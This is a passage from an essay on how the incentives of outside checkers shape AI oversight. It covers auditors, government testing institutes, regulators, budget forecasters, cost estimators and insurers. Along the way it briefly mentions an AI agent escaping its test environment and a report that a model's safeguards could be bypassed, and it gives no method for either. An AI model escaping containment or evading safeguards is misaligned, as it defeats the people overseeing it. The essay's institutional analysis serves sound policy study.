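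No auditor gave false approval in the 25 cases without a right of reply, but the sample is small. Even if the true failure rate were 12%, 25 cases would include no false approvals about 4% of the time. Nobody was paying these auditors or threatening to replace them, so ending payment by the client would not have helped. Banning replies would be a mistake, because companies sometimes use them to correct real errors. Strange Loop Canon suggests instead that an auditor who has called a claim unsupported should approve it only after receiving evidence for it or explaining why the claim no longer matters. Human evaluators could follow the same rule, and publishing their first verdict beside the final one would let outsiders check whether they did.

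## Government testers, regulators and watchdogs

Governments can avoid two of the main problems with outside evaluators by paying inspectors from taxes instead of client fees and by passing laws that force companies to open their records. The British and American institutes that test advanced AI models run on public money, but neither can legally require a company to hand over a model. Other public bodies have stronger powers, but some have only begun to use them on AI companies, and others can use them only on the government itself.

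### What each body can demand and publish

The second column of this table is partly inference, because no statute lists what earns an agency's officials a promotion.

| Body | Rewarded mainly for | Who appoints and funds it | Can it compel a company to open up? | Can it publish against its government's wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Findings that ministers and companies can use | The science ministry | No | It has no legal right to |
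| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Tests and standards that help American AI | The Commerce Department, with money from Congress | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Yes, with fines | Against a member state's wishes, but not the Commission's |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Winning cases against unfair or deceptive firms | The president, with Senate approval; Congress funds it | Yes, both records and testimony | It can sue in public, but the president has dismissed members |
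| State attorneys general | Winning cases that voters like | Voters in most states; state legislatures fund them | Yes, under state law | Yes, if Washington objects |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Preventing attacks | The president, with Senate approval; Congress funds them | Not under the June 2026 order on AI | No |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Finding waste and failure in federal programmes | The president, from names that a congressional commission suggests; Congress funds it | Mostly government records only | Yes |
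| UK National Audit Office (NAO) | Finding waste and failure in British programmes | The Crown, after a vote in the House of Commons; Parliament funds it | Mostly government records only | Yes |
| Growth ministries, such as the Commerce Department | Investment, exports and jobs | The president or prime minister | Commerce can restrict exports | They speak for the government |

The American testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took the name in the table, abbreviated CAISSI, this autumn, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a government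 loan and puts the total at about $15 million for the year, with the British institute getting almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million.

The EU AI Office has the most power over models. Under the AI Act, it can ask for documents, test a model itself, and have the Commission restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. These enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so there is little record to judge. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists whose job explicitly includes sending the Office formal alerts about dangerous models. But the Commission, which also wants Europe to have a large AI industry, selects the panel.

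The heads of the GAO and the NAO have the safest jobs. The head of the GAO serves 15 years and the head of the NAO ten, neither can serve a second term, and only the legislature can remove them. They can therefore publish a report that angers a minister and still be in office after the minister leaves. But their job is to audit government, not to decide whether a new model is dangerous. The NAO could report that the AI Security Institute is badly run, though it can't legally question the merits of the policy the institute serves.

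State attorneys general have a different kind of independence, because most are elected. Suing an unpopular technology company can help one who hopes to become governor. This is bonus *A* in the toy model, the reward for raising an alarm before anyone knows whether it is right. But a court eventually examines the evidence, so a careless case can end in an embarrassing defeat.

### Blame for disasters and blame for delay

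In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is also the standard example of how the public blames officials. In the early 1960s one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. President Kennedy gave her a medal. If she had delayed a good drug for as long, most of the patients who suffered would never have heard of her.

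This gives officials a reason to be more cautious than the public would want. Suppose an official loses 100 from a missed danger and only 2 from a false alarm, because the company and its customers bear most of the losses from a delay. If the official loses nothing by giving a true warning, they do best to report a danger when its probability is above 2/102, or about 2%. Society's threshold in the earlier example was 5%. When the probability is between 2% and 5%, the official would block models that the public would be better off having.

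The calculation assumes that the official can block a model and keep the job. A tester who relies on voluntary access may lose access to the next model after an unwelcome report, and one whose department promotes the industry may lose money or a promotion. If the tester's loss from giving a warning is 30 on the same scale, the threshold rises from 2% to 31%. A government whose officials raise alarms too readily can therefore also have testers who are too slow to warn.

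Secrecy can reduce the tester's penalties both for giving a warning and for missing a danger. A confidential warning embarrasses fewer people, so the penalty for giving one might fall from 30 to 5. But if nobody outside can find out what the tester knew, the penalty for a missed danger might fall from 100 to 20. The threshold is then 7/22, or 32%, almost the same as before. With these invented numbers, the tester is about as willing to speak up, but far fewer people hear the warning, and a superior can ignore it without anyone noticing.

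Growth ministries face the opposite problem from the FDA's. They can announce a new data centre as soon as a company agrees to build it, but a danger missed by a rushed test may not appear until another government is in office. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's mission to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities" could conflict with its testing centre's work on safety. Britain's science ministry has a similar conflict because it runs the AI Security Institute and has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

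Some members of Congress have discussed moving the American centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. This would replace one interest with another, since the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and the War Department (the Pentagon) wants to use their models. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would probably do more to make the centre candid than a new parent department would.

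### What the testing institutes have published

Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would focus on crime and national security and not on bias or free speech. The US government renamed its institute in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. He said the renamed centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. His predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had spoken of "guidelines that will strengthen our safety and security" when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced new members of the institute's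 leadership team.

Both bodies kept testing after they were renamed and can still find dangerous flaws, but a narrower remit affects which bad news they look for. If a British tester discovers that a model discriminates against job applicants, that is no longer the institute's concern. A centre that is supposed to "enhance" the products it evaluates also has a reason to see a harsh result as its own failure.

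CAISI's best-known public criticisms were of Chinese models. It published unfavourable evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026. In a June 2026 letter, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing and praised this work for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The findings may well be accurate, but they were bad news for a foreign competitor and welcome to the department that published them, so they are little evidence of whether CAISI would publish something equally damaging about an American company.

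Some evidence suggests that CAISI would at least tell the company. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable all include several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from CAISI. These findings are useful, but they are also convenient for the companies, which chose to publish them and could usually add that they had fixed the problem.

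In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it had reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, described this as a pause while officials implemented a new executive order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. One reason was concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is a fair argument for withholding technical details but a weaker one for withholding the conclusion. By November CAISI had not resumed its reports, according to ABC News.

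The centre, which is housed in the standards institute NIST, still publishes on how to test. In November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). A month earlier, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISSI. Scale tested about 30 models and found that when they identified a possible harmful use for a question, they still answered it in most cases. The finding is unwelcome news for the whole industry, but it came from a private company in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025.

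The centre's leaders have had very little job security. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this arrangement will soften the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, since the president may still listen to an adviser he can easily fire.

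These events don't prove that the administration punished anyone for a particular finding. But the next director will have no fixed term and will know that Burns lasted four days.

Parliament or Congress can protect a government tester by writing its duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would do this for the American centre and raise its funding to $20 million. OpenAI has called for a stronger centre too. A company might sincerely want a competent tester. It might also prefer a tester with no power over it to the state laws and sudden federal orders it could otherwise face.

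Britain's institute has more money and stability, and was still issuing technical guidance in October (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). But a foreign government can interrupt its access to models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the British until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The companies released the models on September 22, so if the report is right, the public got them before the British testers did. There is no sign that the British had offended anyone, but they were working with models that the two American companies could decline to send.

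### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier draft in May, hours before the ceremony, over fears that it would slow American companies in their race with China. Just Security points out that the order cites no law under which the government could require access, and the order says it is not intended to create a licensing system.

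Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Claude Mythos 5 had powerful hacking abilities, and Claude Fable 5 was the version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as formally a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Anthropic withdrew both models. On June 26 Commerce let the company supply Mythos to a small group of approved organisations, according to Stratfor. Both models were available again on July 1.

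The bad news that led to the order was apparently a report from Amazon that someone could get past the model's safeguards. Amazon took its concerns to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), although he doesn't oversee AI testing. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so it had reasons both to keep quiet and to speak. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, but its results had little influence on the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on any agreed test or threshold.

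One would expect officials to behave this way if they fear blame for a disaster and suffer little for a false alarm. They had a frightening report, a power they could use immediately, and no obligation to publish their reasons. The harm fell on Anthropic and its customers. The power may not have been suitable either. An essay from the Harvard Law Review objects to the theory that letting foreigners use a model exports its outputs, on the grounds that the outputs don't exist until somebody asks for them. Commerce could instead have listed the models themselves as controlled goods, but the Trump administration had scrapped the rule that would have created the relevant category.

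Nobody outside the government can say whether the order was a false alarm. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the company resisted the Pentagon's terms for using its models, so Transformer found it hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to hurt a company that officials disliked. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank very critical of Trump, concedes that the action may have been legitimate. If Commerce had published a test result and a threshold, outsiders could at least have debated the evidence.

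The order could also make companies more reluctant to report their own models' dangers. In April, Anthropic itself announced Mythos's hacking abilities and held the model back. A competitor might conclude that Anthropic should have said less. There is little sign of that so far, since OpenAI later disclosed Astra's critical cyber capabilities. But OpenAI had also learned to consult the government before a launch. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. Officials cleared a broad release about two weeks later.

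### The secret access framework

The administration completed the June order's voluntary framework in early August and told companies that it would not publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. According to The Next Web, the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for including a model are classified, but the framework itself is not. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

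Some of the secrecy makes sense, because a developer that has seen the test questions can train its model to pass, and a detailed list of what a model can break into would help criminals. Neither reason applies to a list of participating companies or to the rules for delaying a release. Semafor found that people in the industry worried firms would not volunteer for a process they hadn't been told about.

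The leaked details suggest that the framework has gaps. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, which the public can't download, and only those that are state of the art, a term it doesn't clearly define. An early warning would be more useful for an open model, because the developer can't recall copies from other people's computers. If testers miss something in a closed model, the developer can still withdraw it, as Anthropic did with one in June.

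Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare in October, lists uncertainties that include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, both there and in his Center for American Progress article. Some people with very different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same view in June, after the Fable order and the limited release of GPT-5.6.

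Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal agencies for documents about the framework. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported the nonprofit's complaint that the public knew almost nothing about who took part or what legal authority the reviews had. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

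The refusal matters more because the order gave the classified tests to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. These agencies have strong reasons to look hard for hacking abilities, which an enemy might use against the United States and which the NSA might want for itself. They have much less reason to tell the public that a model is unsafe. If a model later causes harm, outsiders won't be able to find out whether the agencies missed the danger, reported it to someone who ignored it, or never received the model.

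Congress could check this without publishing the tests by asking the GAO to examine how often the agencies raised concerns and what happened afterwards. The government holds the relevant records, so the GAO has the power to inspect them, though intelligence agencies have resisted its audits in the past.

### Whether the FTC's subpoenas discourage disclosure

On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. According to Curi's source, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC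 subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and has no special law on dangerous AI. Under the general ban, it can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. A company that publishes detailed safety promises and frank accounts of its failures gives investigators more material than one that publishes neither. If the FTC subpoenas a frank company, the company's lawyers may well advise it to publish less in the future.

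The FTC is arguably penalising concealment. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that its investigation began amid scrutiny of incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. Subpoenas reach internal records, so a company can no longer hide an incident from the government by keeping it out of the press. An honest company also gains if the FTC punishes competitors that hide their failures.

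Both arguments can be right, depending on the penalties and on how likely a hidden incident is to be discovered. Suppose that a company loses 10 if it discloses an incident, and 50 if it hides the incident and is found out. It does better by disclosing when the chance of discovery is above 20%. If the FTC starts building cases on voluntary disclosures, and the loss from disclosing rises to 30, the chance has to exceed 60%. Tripling the penalty for concealment to 150 brings the threshold back to 20%. The FTC can therefore investigate disclosed incidents without discouraging disclosure, provided that it treats hidden ones much more severely.

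Some incidents are much harder to hide than others. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim announced it first. But if an agent escapes its test environment and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else's computer, perhaps only a few employees will ever know. Enforcement is most likely to discourage reports of near misses like this. These reports are also among the most useful warnings, because other companies could learn from them before anybody is hurt.

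American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. The FTC could offer AI companies something similar by announcing lower penalties for incidents that they report within a fixed time, so that they know in advance that reporting will count in their favour.

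Safety promises need a different remedy, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by not making it. OpenAI may have done this in the document it wrote for California's transparency law, if its critics are right about what the document leaves out. California requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. These developers can't avoid penalties by staying silent, but they can still write promises that are easy to keep.

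## Evidence from independent budget forecasters and cost estimators

Few governments let anyone outside their control judge AI models, but many accept independent scrutiny of their own finances. Finance ministers have a reason to forecast fast growth, because it lets them promise tax cuts now and the shortfall may arrive under a successor. Agencies that want a railway or a missile have a similar reason to underestimate its cost, because politicians rarely cancel a half-built project. Dozens of countries have therefore made a separate permanent body responsible for producing the forecast or a second version of it.

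Independent estimates may be more accurate than official ones, but ministers may ignore them, or use them and overspend anyway. The estimates' accuracy, their use by ministers and their effect on spending therefore each need separate evidence.

### How far official budgets err

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and its Implications*, compared governments' budget forecasts in 33 countries with the actual results. According to NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011), budget balances were on average worse than forecast by 0.2% of GDP (a country's annual output) one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In Britain and the United States, the three-year error was about 3% of GDP, roughly as large as their average deficit. Both governments repeatedly and wrongly predicted that the deficit would disappear.

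Rules against large deficits can worsen over-optimism in official budget forecasts. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that before the financial crisis only one euro-area forecast made two years ahead predicted a breach, although euro members broke the limit more often than other countries. The bias was especially large among euro governments already over the limit, whose one-year forecasts were too optimistic by 1.7% of GDP more than those of non-euro governments with deficits above 3%. Holden Karnofsky described similar pressure on Anthropic's risk assessors.

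Some official forecasters are too pessimistic. Frankel and Schreger note that Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because the government had promised a balanced budget and didn't want to miss the target. If officials padded these cautious forecasts to protect the government from embarrassment, the forecasts were no more honest than optimistic ones.

### Whether a second forecast helps

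There is some direct evidence that independent forecasters are more accurate. Frankel and Schreger cite a study from 2000 that found the White House was worse at predicting growth, inflation and unemployment than the central bank or the Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress.

They ran their own test on 15 European countries to see whether a government's forecasts are less biased when an independent body publishes its own. They put the reduction in bias at more than 2% of GDP for euro members. That figure seems too high, because it leaves out a separate term in their equation for having such a body. With that term included, the reduction is about 1.3% of GDP for forecasts one year ahead and 1.5% for forecasts two years ahead, for a country with a balanced budget and output on trend. Their calculation for euro members already over the deficit limit does include every term, and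 it gives reductions of 2.7% one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead.

These are large effects for bodies that no EU government was legally obliged to follow. Austria's government had to publicly justify any departure from an outside institute's forecasts, but elsewhere the only pressure was often the embarrassment of an independent forecast that differed from the government's. Frankel and Schreger warn, however, that a country that cares about honest forecasts may be more likely to set up an independent body, and would have had less biased forecasts even without one. They also had to assume that each body had published budget forecasts since its creation.

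Later data from 27 EU countries allow a comparison of each country before and after it set up a fiscal council, or budget watchdog. With a council, the absolute error in governments' forecasts of the budget balance before interest payments was smaller by about one percentage point of GDP. Growth forecasts did not clearly improve. One likely reason is that banks and international bodies already published rival growth forecasts, while few outsiders could predict a government's spending. Countries with councils also did better against their own limits on deficits and spending, by about 1% of GDP. Both improvements are only weakly statistically significant, and a government that sets up a council may be tightening its budget for other reasons.

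*Does oversight pay off* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) has a better design for separating cause from coincidence. It uses the different dates at which councils began work in a sample of 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years of a council's creation, but forecasts of revenue and spending took four or five years to improve.

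An independent forecaster can also repeat the government's bias by relying on its data. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that the deficit forecasts of the European Commission and the OECD had, to some extent, the same problems as national governments' forecasts. They attribute this to the agencies' staff lacking information and turning to the governments' own figures, which were already too optimistic. METR similarly had to rely on Anthropic's answers about training when it reviewed the company's sabotage report.

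Chile goes further than Europe by requiring the government to use independent expert panels' estimates of the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit counts as temporary. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms, and the country ran surpluses from 2002 to 2007. But Chile introduced the panels together with a new budget rule, and growth forecasts were not too optimistic in the other commodity-producing countries either. The panels probably had more effect on Chile's budget forecasts than on its growth forecasts, because commodity producers in general were as optimistic about their budgets as other countries were.

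### What the OBR still gets wrong

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the government's official forecasts since 2010. *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026) explains that the chancellor, who runs the Treasury, adopts these forecasts and changes tax or spending plans if they show a breach of the borrowing rules.

The law also requires the OBR to assess its own accuracy every year. In its 2025 review, quoted by the financial news service MNI, the OBR found that since 2010 it had underestimated economic growth one year ahead by an average of 0.4 percentage points and overestimated it five years ahead by 0.7. Forecasters outside government made nearly the same errors, with growth forecasts 0.5 points too low one year ahead and 0.6 too high five years ahead. They had no budget to defend, so most of the OBR's errors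 probably come from the ordinary difficulty of forecasting. A minister told Parliament that the OBR's forecasts of output and borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones, according to Parallel Parliament, but the forecasts cover different years, and some years are much harder to predict.

The OBR's longest-running mistake has been to expect a recovery in productivity growth that didn't come. Productivity, the amount workers produce in an hour, grew by 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5% a year in the decade after. The OBR cut its long-range forecast by 0.6 percentage points in November 2017 and by another 0.1 in March 2020 (Christensen and Thwaites, *Trend setters*, 2025). In March 2025 it still expected growth to reach about 1.25% a year, although the average since the pandemic had been 0.1%.

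Castle and colleagues blame a forecasting model that the Treasury built in the 1970s. When a shock permanently lowers the growth rate, the model keeps predicting a return to the old rate. Their alternative averages over the previous two years, and before the pandemic it was more accurate than the OBR at forecasting productivity more than about five quarters ahead. However, they are promoting their own method, and a forecaster who follows recent data closely will be slow to notice a real recovery. The Treasury model is also only part of the explanation, since OBR staff choose the trend that goes into it and are reluctant to change that trend until the evidence is well established.

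Independence may even have contributed to the delay, because a body whose authority rests on its reputation has to explain why it is changing a number now and why it didn't earlier. An auditor who has approved doubtful accounts has the same problem the following year. Politics is harder to rule out here than in the overall record, because by 2025 the OBR's figure was well above those of most other forecasters, including the Bank of England, and the error suited every chancellor. Christensen and Thwaites want the OBR to review the assumption every year and publish its conclusions before the detailed budget forecast begins, so that a change would need less explaining.

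The OBR eventually downgraded its productivity forecast, at a very inconvenient time. Christensen and Thwaites estimated that cutting productivity growth by 0.2 points a year would leave a £14 billion shortfall in the 2029–30 budget. *Treasury pressing OBR over growth plan amid tension over downgrade* (Stewart, 2025) reported that Treasury officials were frustrated and pressed the OBR to give the government credit for its growth plans. The OBR cut its forecast anyway in November 2025, to between 0.7% and 1.0% a year, according to Moore in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*.

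Ministers can still influence the forecast by making promises. The OBR has to assume that the government will carry out its stated policy, so a chancellor can meet a borrowing rule by announcing future spending cuts that few people expect to happen. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) criticises one of the current rules on these grounds. An AI risk assessor would have the same problem if they had to assume that every planned safeguard would arrive on time and work.

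Ministers also control information that forecasters need. In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the coming financial year, but it borrowed £152 billion, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). Much of the difference came from high interest costs and from extra spending that a new government announced that autumn, which no forecaster working from stated policy could have included. But the Treasury had known of about £9.5 billion in pressures on departments' budgets and hadn't told the OBR. Recommendations since then include letting the OBR speak directly to departments' finance chiefs and explicitly allowing it to forecast that departments will overspend, according to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body.

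It is less clear that Britain's finances are better as a result. IFS's *Chancellors' responses to economic news* found that borrowing had exceeded the median forecast three-quarters of the time since 1982–83, and it lists the 2010s, when the OBR already existed, among the periods with the most optimistic forecasts. The Resolution Foundation's *The OBR* estimates that having a fiscal watchdog saves Britain £37 billion to £55 billion a year in borrowing costs. The estimate applies results from academic studies to Britain's debt, so it depends on whether those studies separated the effect of watchdogs from the effect of careful government in general.

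### Norway's outside reviewers

Norway applies a similar idea to individual projects. Since 2000 its Ministry of Finance has required an outside review of the cost of large state investments, such as roads, railways and military equipment, before Parliament approves the money. The requirement originally covered projects above 500 million kroner, and the threshold has since risen.

1. The agency that wants the project prepares a detailed plan and its own cost estimate.
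2. A consulting firm checks the plan and makes a separate estimate. The firm comes from a small pool that the Ministry of Finance selects by competition. It estimates a range of possible costs and how likely each is.
3. Parliament normally authorises about the amount that has an 85% chance of being enough, minus savings that the agency has identified in advance and could make if money ran short.
4. The agency normally gets a budget near the median, which the project is as likely to exceed as not. Its parent ministry keeps the rest as a reserve, and the agency has to ask for it.

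Suppose the reviewers think a tunnel has a 50% chance of costing no more than 1 billion kroner and an 85% chance of costing no more than 1.2 billion. If there are no savings to deduct, Parliament authorises 1.2 billion and the agency gets 1 billion. The ministry holds back the other 200 million, so the agency can't simply plan to spend it. Admitting uncertainty adds to this reserve and doesn't automatically end the project, so everyone finds it easier to admit.

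The scheme's record is good. Knut Samset and Gro Holst Volden, researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, found that 32 of the first 40 completed projects stayed within the amount Parliament had authorised. If the reviewers' 85% figures were accurate, the expected number would be 34, and chance could easily explain the difference. This close match matters more than the low number of overruns, because reviewers could avoid overruns by setting every estimate very high.

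It is harder to establish how much the reviews helped. James Odeck studied 620 Norwegian road projects from 1992 to 1995, before the scheme, and found an average overrun of only about 8%, with larger percentage overruns on smaller projects. Some agencies were already adopting their own probability-based estimates in the 1990s. The scheme also changed the budget used to measure overruns. If the tunnel cost 1.1 billion kroner, it would be 10% over a budget set at the median but comfortably within the one Parliament authorised.

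The reviews also came late. Morten Welde and Odeck showed that estimates for Norwegian roads often rose steeply before the formal budget decision, when politicians may already have committed to a road because it looked cheap. In 2005 Norway added an earlier review, in which outside consultants compare different ways of meeting a need, including doing very little, but the cabinet doesn't have to choose the option they rank highest. Norway's evidence on accuracy and use is therefore strong for the final budget, but much weaker on whether the country chooses the right projects.

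### The Pentagon's second opinion

The US Department of Defense has had a group of independent cost estimators since 1972, and in 1983 Congress began requiring their estimates for major weapons. The estimators work separately from the office that manages the weapon and rely heavily on what similar weapons cost. But they belong to the department that wants the weapon, and for decades the law required officials only to consider their estimate.

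The Army kept its own cost estimate for Future Combat Systems, a planned family of networked vehicles, drones and sensors, despite a higher independent one. The Army's estimate was about $160 billion, while in 2006 the independent estimators put the cost at $203 billion to $234 billion. The defence secretary cancelled the vehicles and broke up the programme in 2009, so we can't know which estimate was closer.

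The GAO, Congress's auditor, calculated that 96 major weapons programmes were together running $296 billion over their first full estimates. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 gave the estimators a stronger office, called Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), whose director the Senate must confirm. It also required officials to disclose their confidence in a programme's cost estimate and to explain any confidence level below 80%. Congress dropped the 80% threshold less than two years later.

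CAPE's 2016 cost estimate for the Sentinel nuclear missile was clearly closer than the Air Force's, but still much too low. The Air Force estimated about $62 billion and CAPE $85 billion, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief adopted CAPE's figure. In July 2024 the Pentagon put the cost at about $141 billion, 81% above the baseline it had set in 2020. These estimates use different price bases, so the comparison is rough. Most of the increase came from the launch sites and command centres on the ground, not the missile. The Pentagon decided to continue because it considered the missile essential.

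Studies offer little evidence that reform reduced cost growth. David McNicol and Linda Wu, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, examined programmes that began over several decades before the 2009 act. They found that changes in the Pentagon's acquisition rules made little detectable difference, but that programmes approved when defence budgets were tight later had much higher cost growth than those approved when money was plentiful. One plausible reason is that the armed services compete harder for scarce money by promising more for less.

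GAO was more positive about the 2009 act in a 2012 review, which found it was helping programmes reduce risk early. It was too soon to judge the effect on final costs. Even a clear fall in cost growth would not show how much CAPE had contributed, because the act also changed testing, engineering and competition between contractors. Every major weapon needs an independent estimate, so there is no comparable group without one.

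### Predicting from past projects

CAPE's use of past weapons programs to estimate costs resembles a method that Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, developed for public works. In 2002 he and two colleagues published a study of 258 transport projects and found that about nine in ten had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28%, and for railways it was 45%. They argued that honest errors were unlikely to fall so consistently in one direction, and that planners were often lying to get projects approved.

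The remedy, reference class forecasting, makes little use of the planners' account of why their project is different. A forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and adds enough to the new estimate to cover a chosen share of those overruns. For British railways, guidance from 2004 based on Flyvbjerg's data recommended adding 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. Planners of a tram line in Edinburgh added a reserve to their basic estimate of £255 million, bringing it to £320 million. The method gave £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance.

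Edinburgh changed the route and eventually opened a shorter network than planned, for £776 million, so the project was not a clean test. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke made a better comparison using 56 projects, mostly in construction. Reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration more accurately than two standard project management methods, and it did best when the past projects were very similar to the new one.

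Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that Flyvbjerg's overruns are inflated because he measured them from early estimates, when the design could still change a lot. If they are right, the recommended additions to the budget are too large for a project with a finished design. A generous addition can also increase costs if contractors learn that the money is available. Norway's reserve protects against this better than giving the agency a larger budget.

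AI companies could use the method for events that happen often. For example, they could estimate how long a new safeguard will hold by starting from how long earlier ones lasted. A company could also schedule testing the way Norway budgets money. It could announce a launch date late enough to have an 85% chance of covering the tests, and let someone outside the product team control the spare weeks. This would make rushed testing less likely.

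Forecasters have no finished cases of catastrophes from which to build a reference class, and even a large class can falsely reassure them about extreme outcomes. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 information technology projects in 2011 and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran by an average of 200%. A budget with an 80% chance of being enough would have been too small for every project in that worst sixth.

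## Insurers, who pay when the estimate is too low

An insurer that underestimates claims pays the difference itself, whereas taxpayers, rather than the estimator, pay when a railway or a missile costs more than estimated. The insurer receives a fixed premium and owes the year's claims whatever they come to, up to the policy's limit. If its estimate is too high, customers can buy from a cheaper insurer. Few other roles lose money for errors in both directions, so some researchers want insurers to judge how dangerous AI companies are.

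### From an estimate to a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss, the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. Suppose an AI company wants a policy that pays up to $100 million, and the insurer sees a 1% chance each year of an accident that would use up the whole amount. The expected loss is $1 million. (These figures are invented.)

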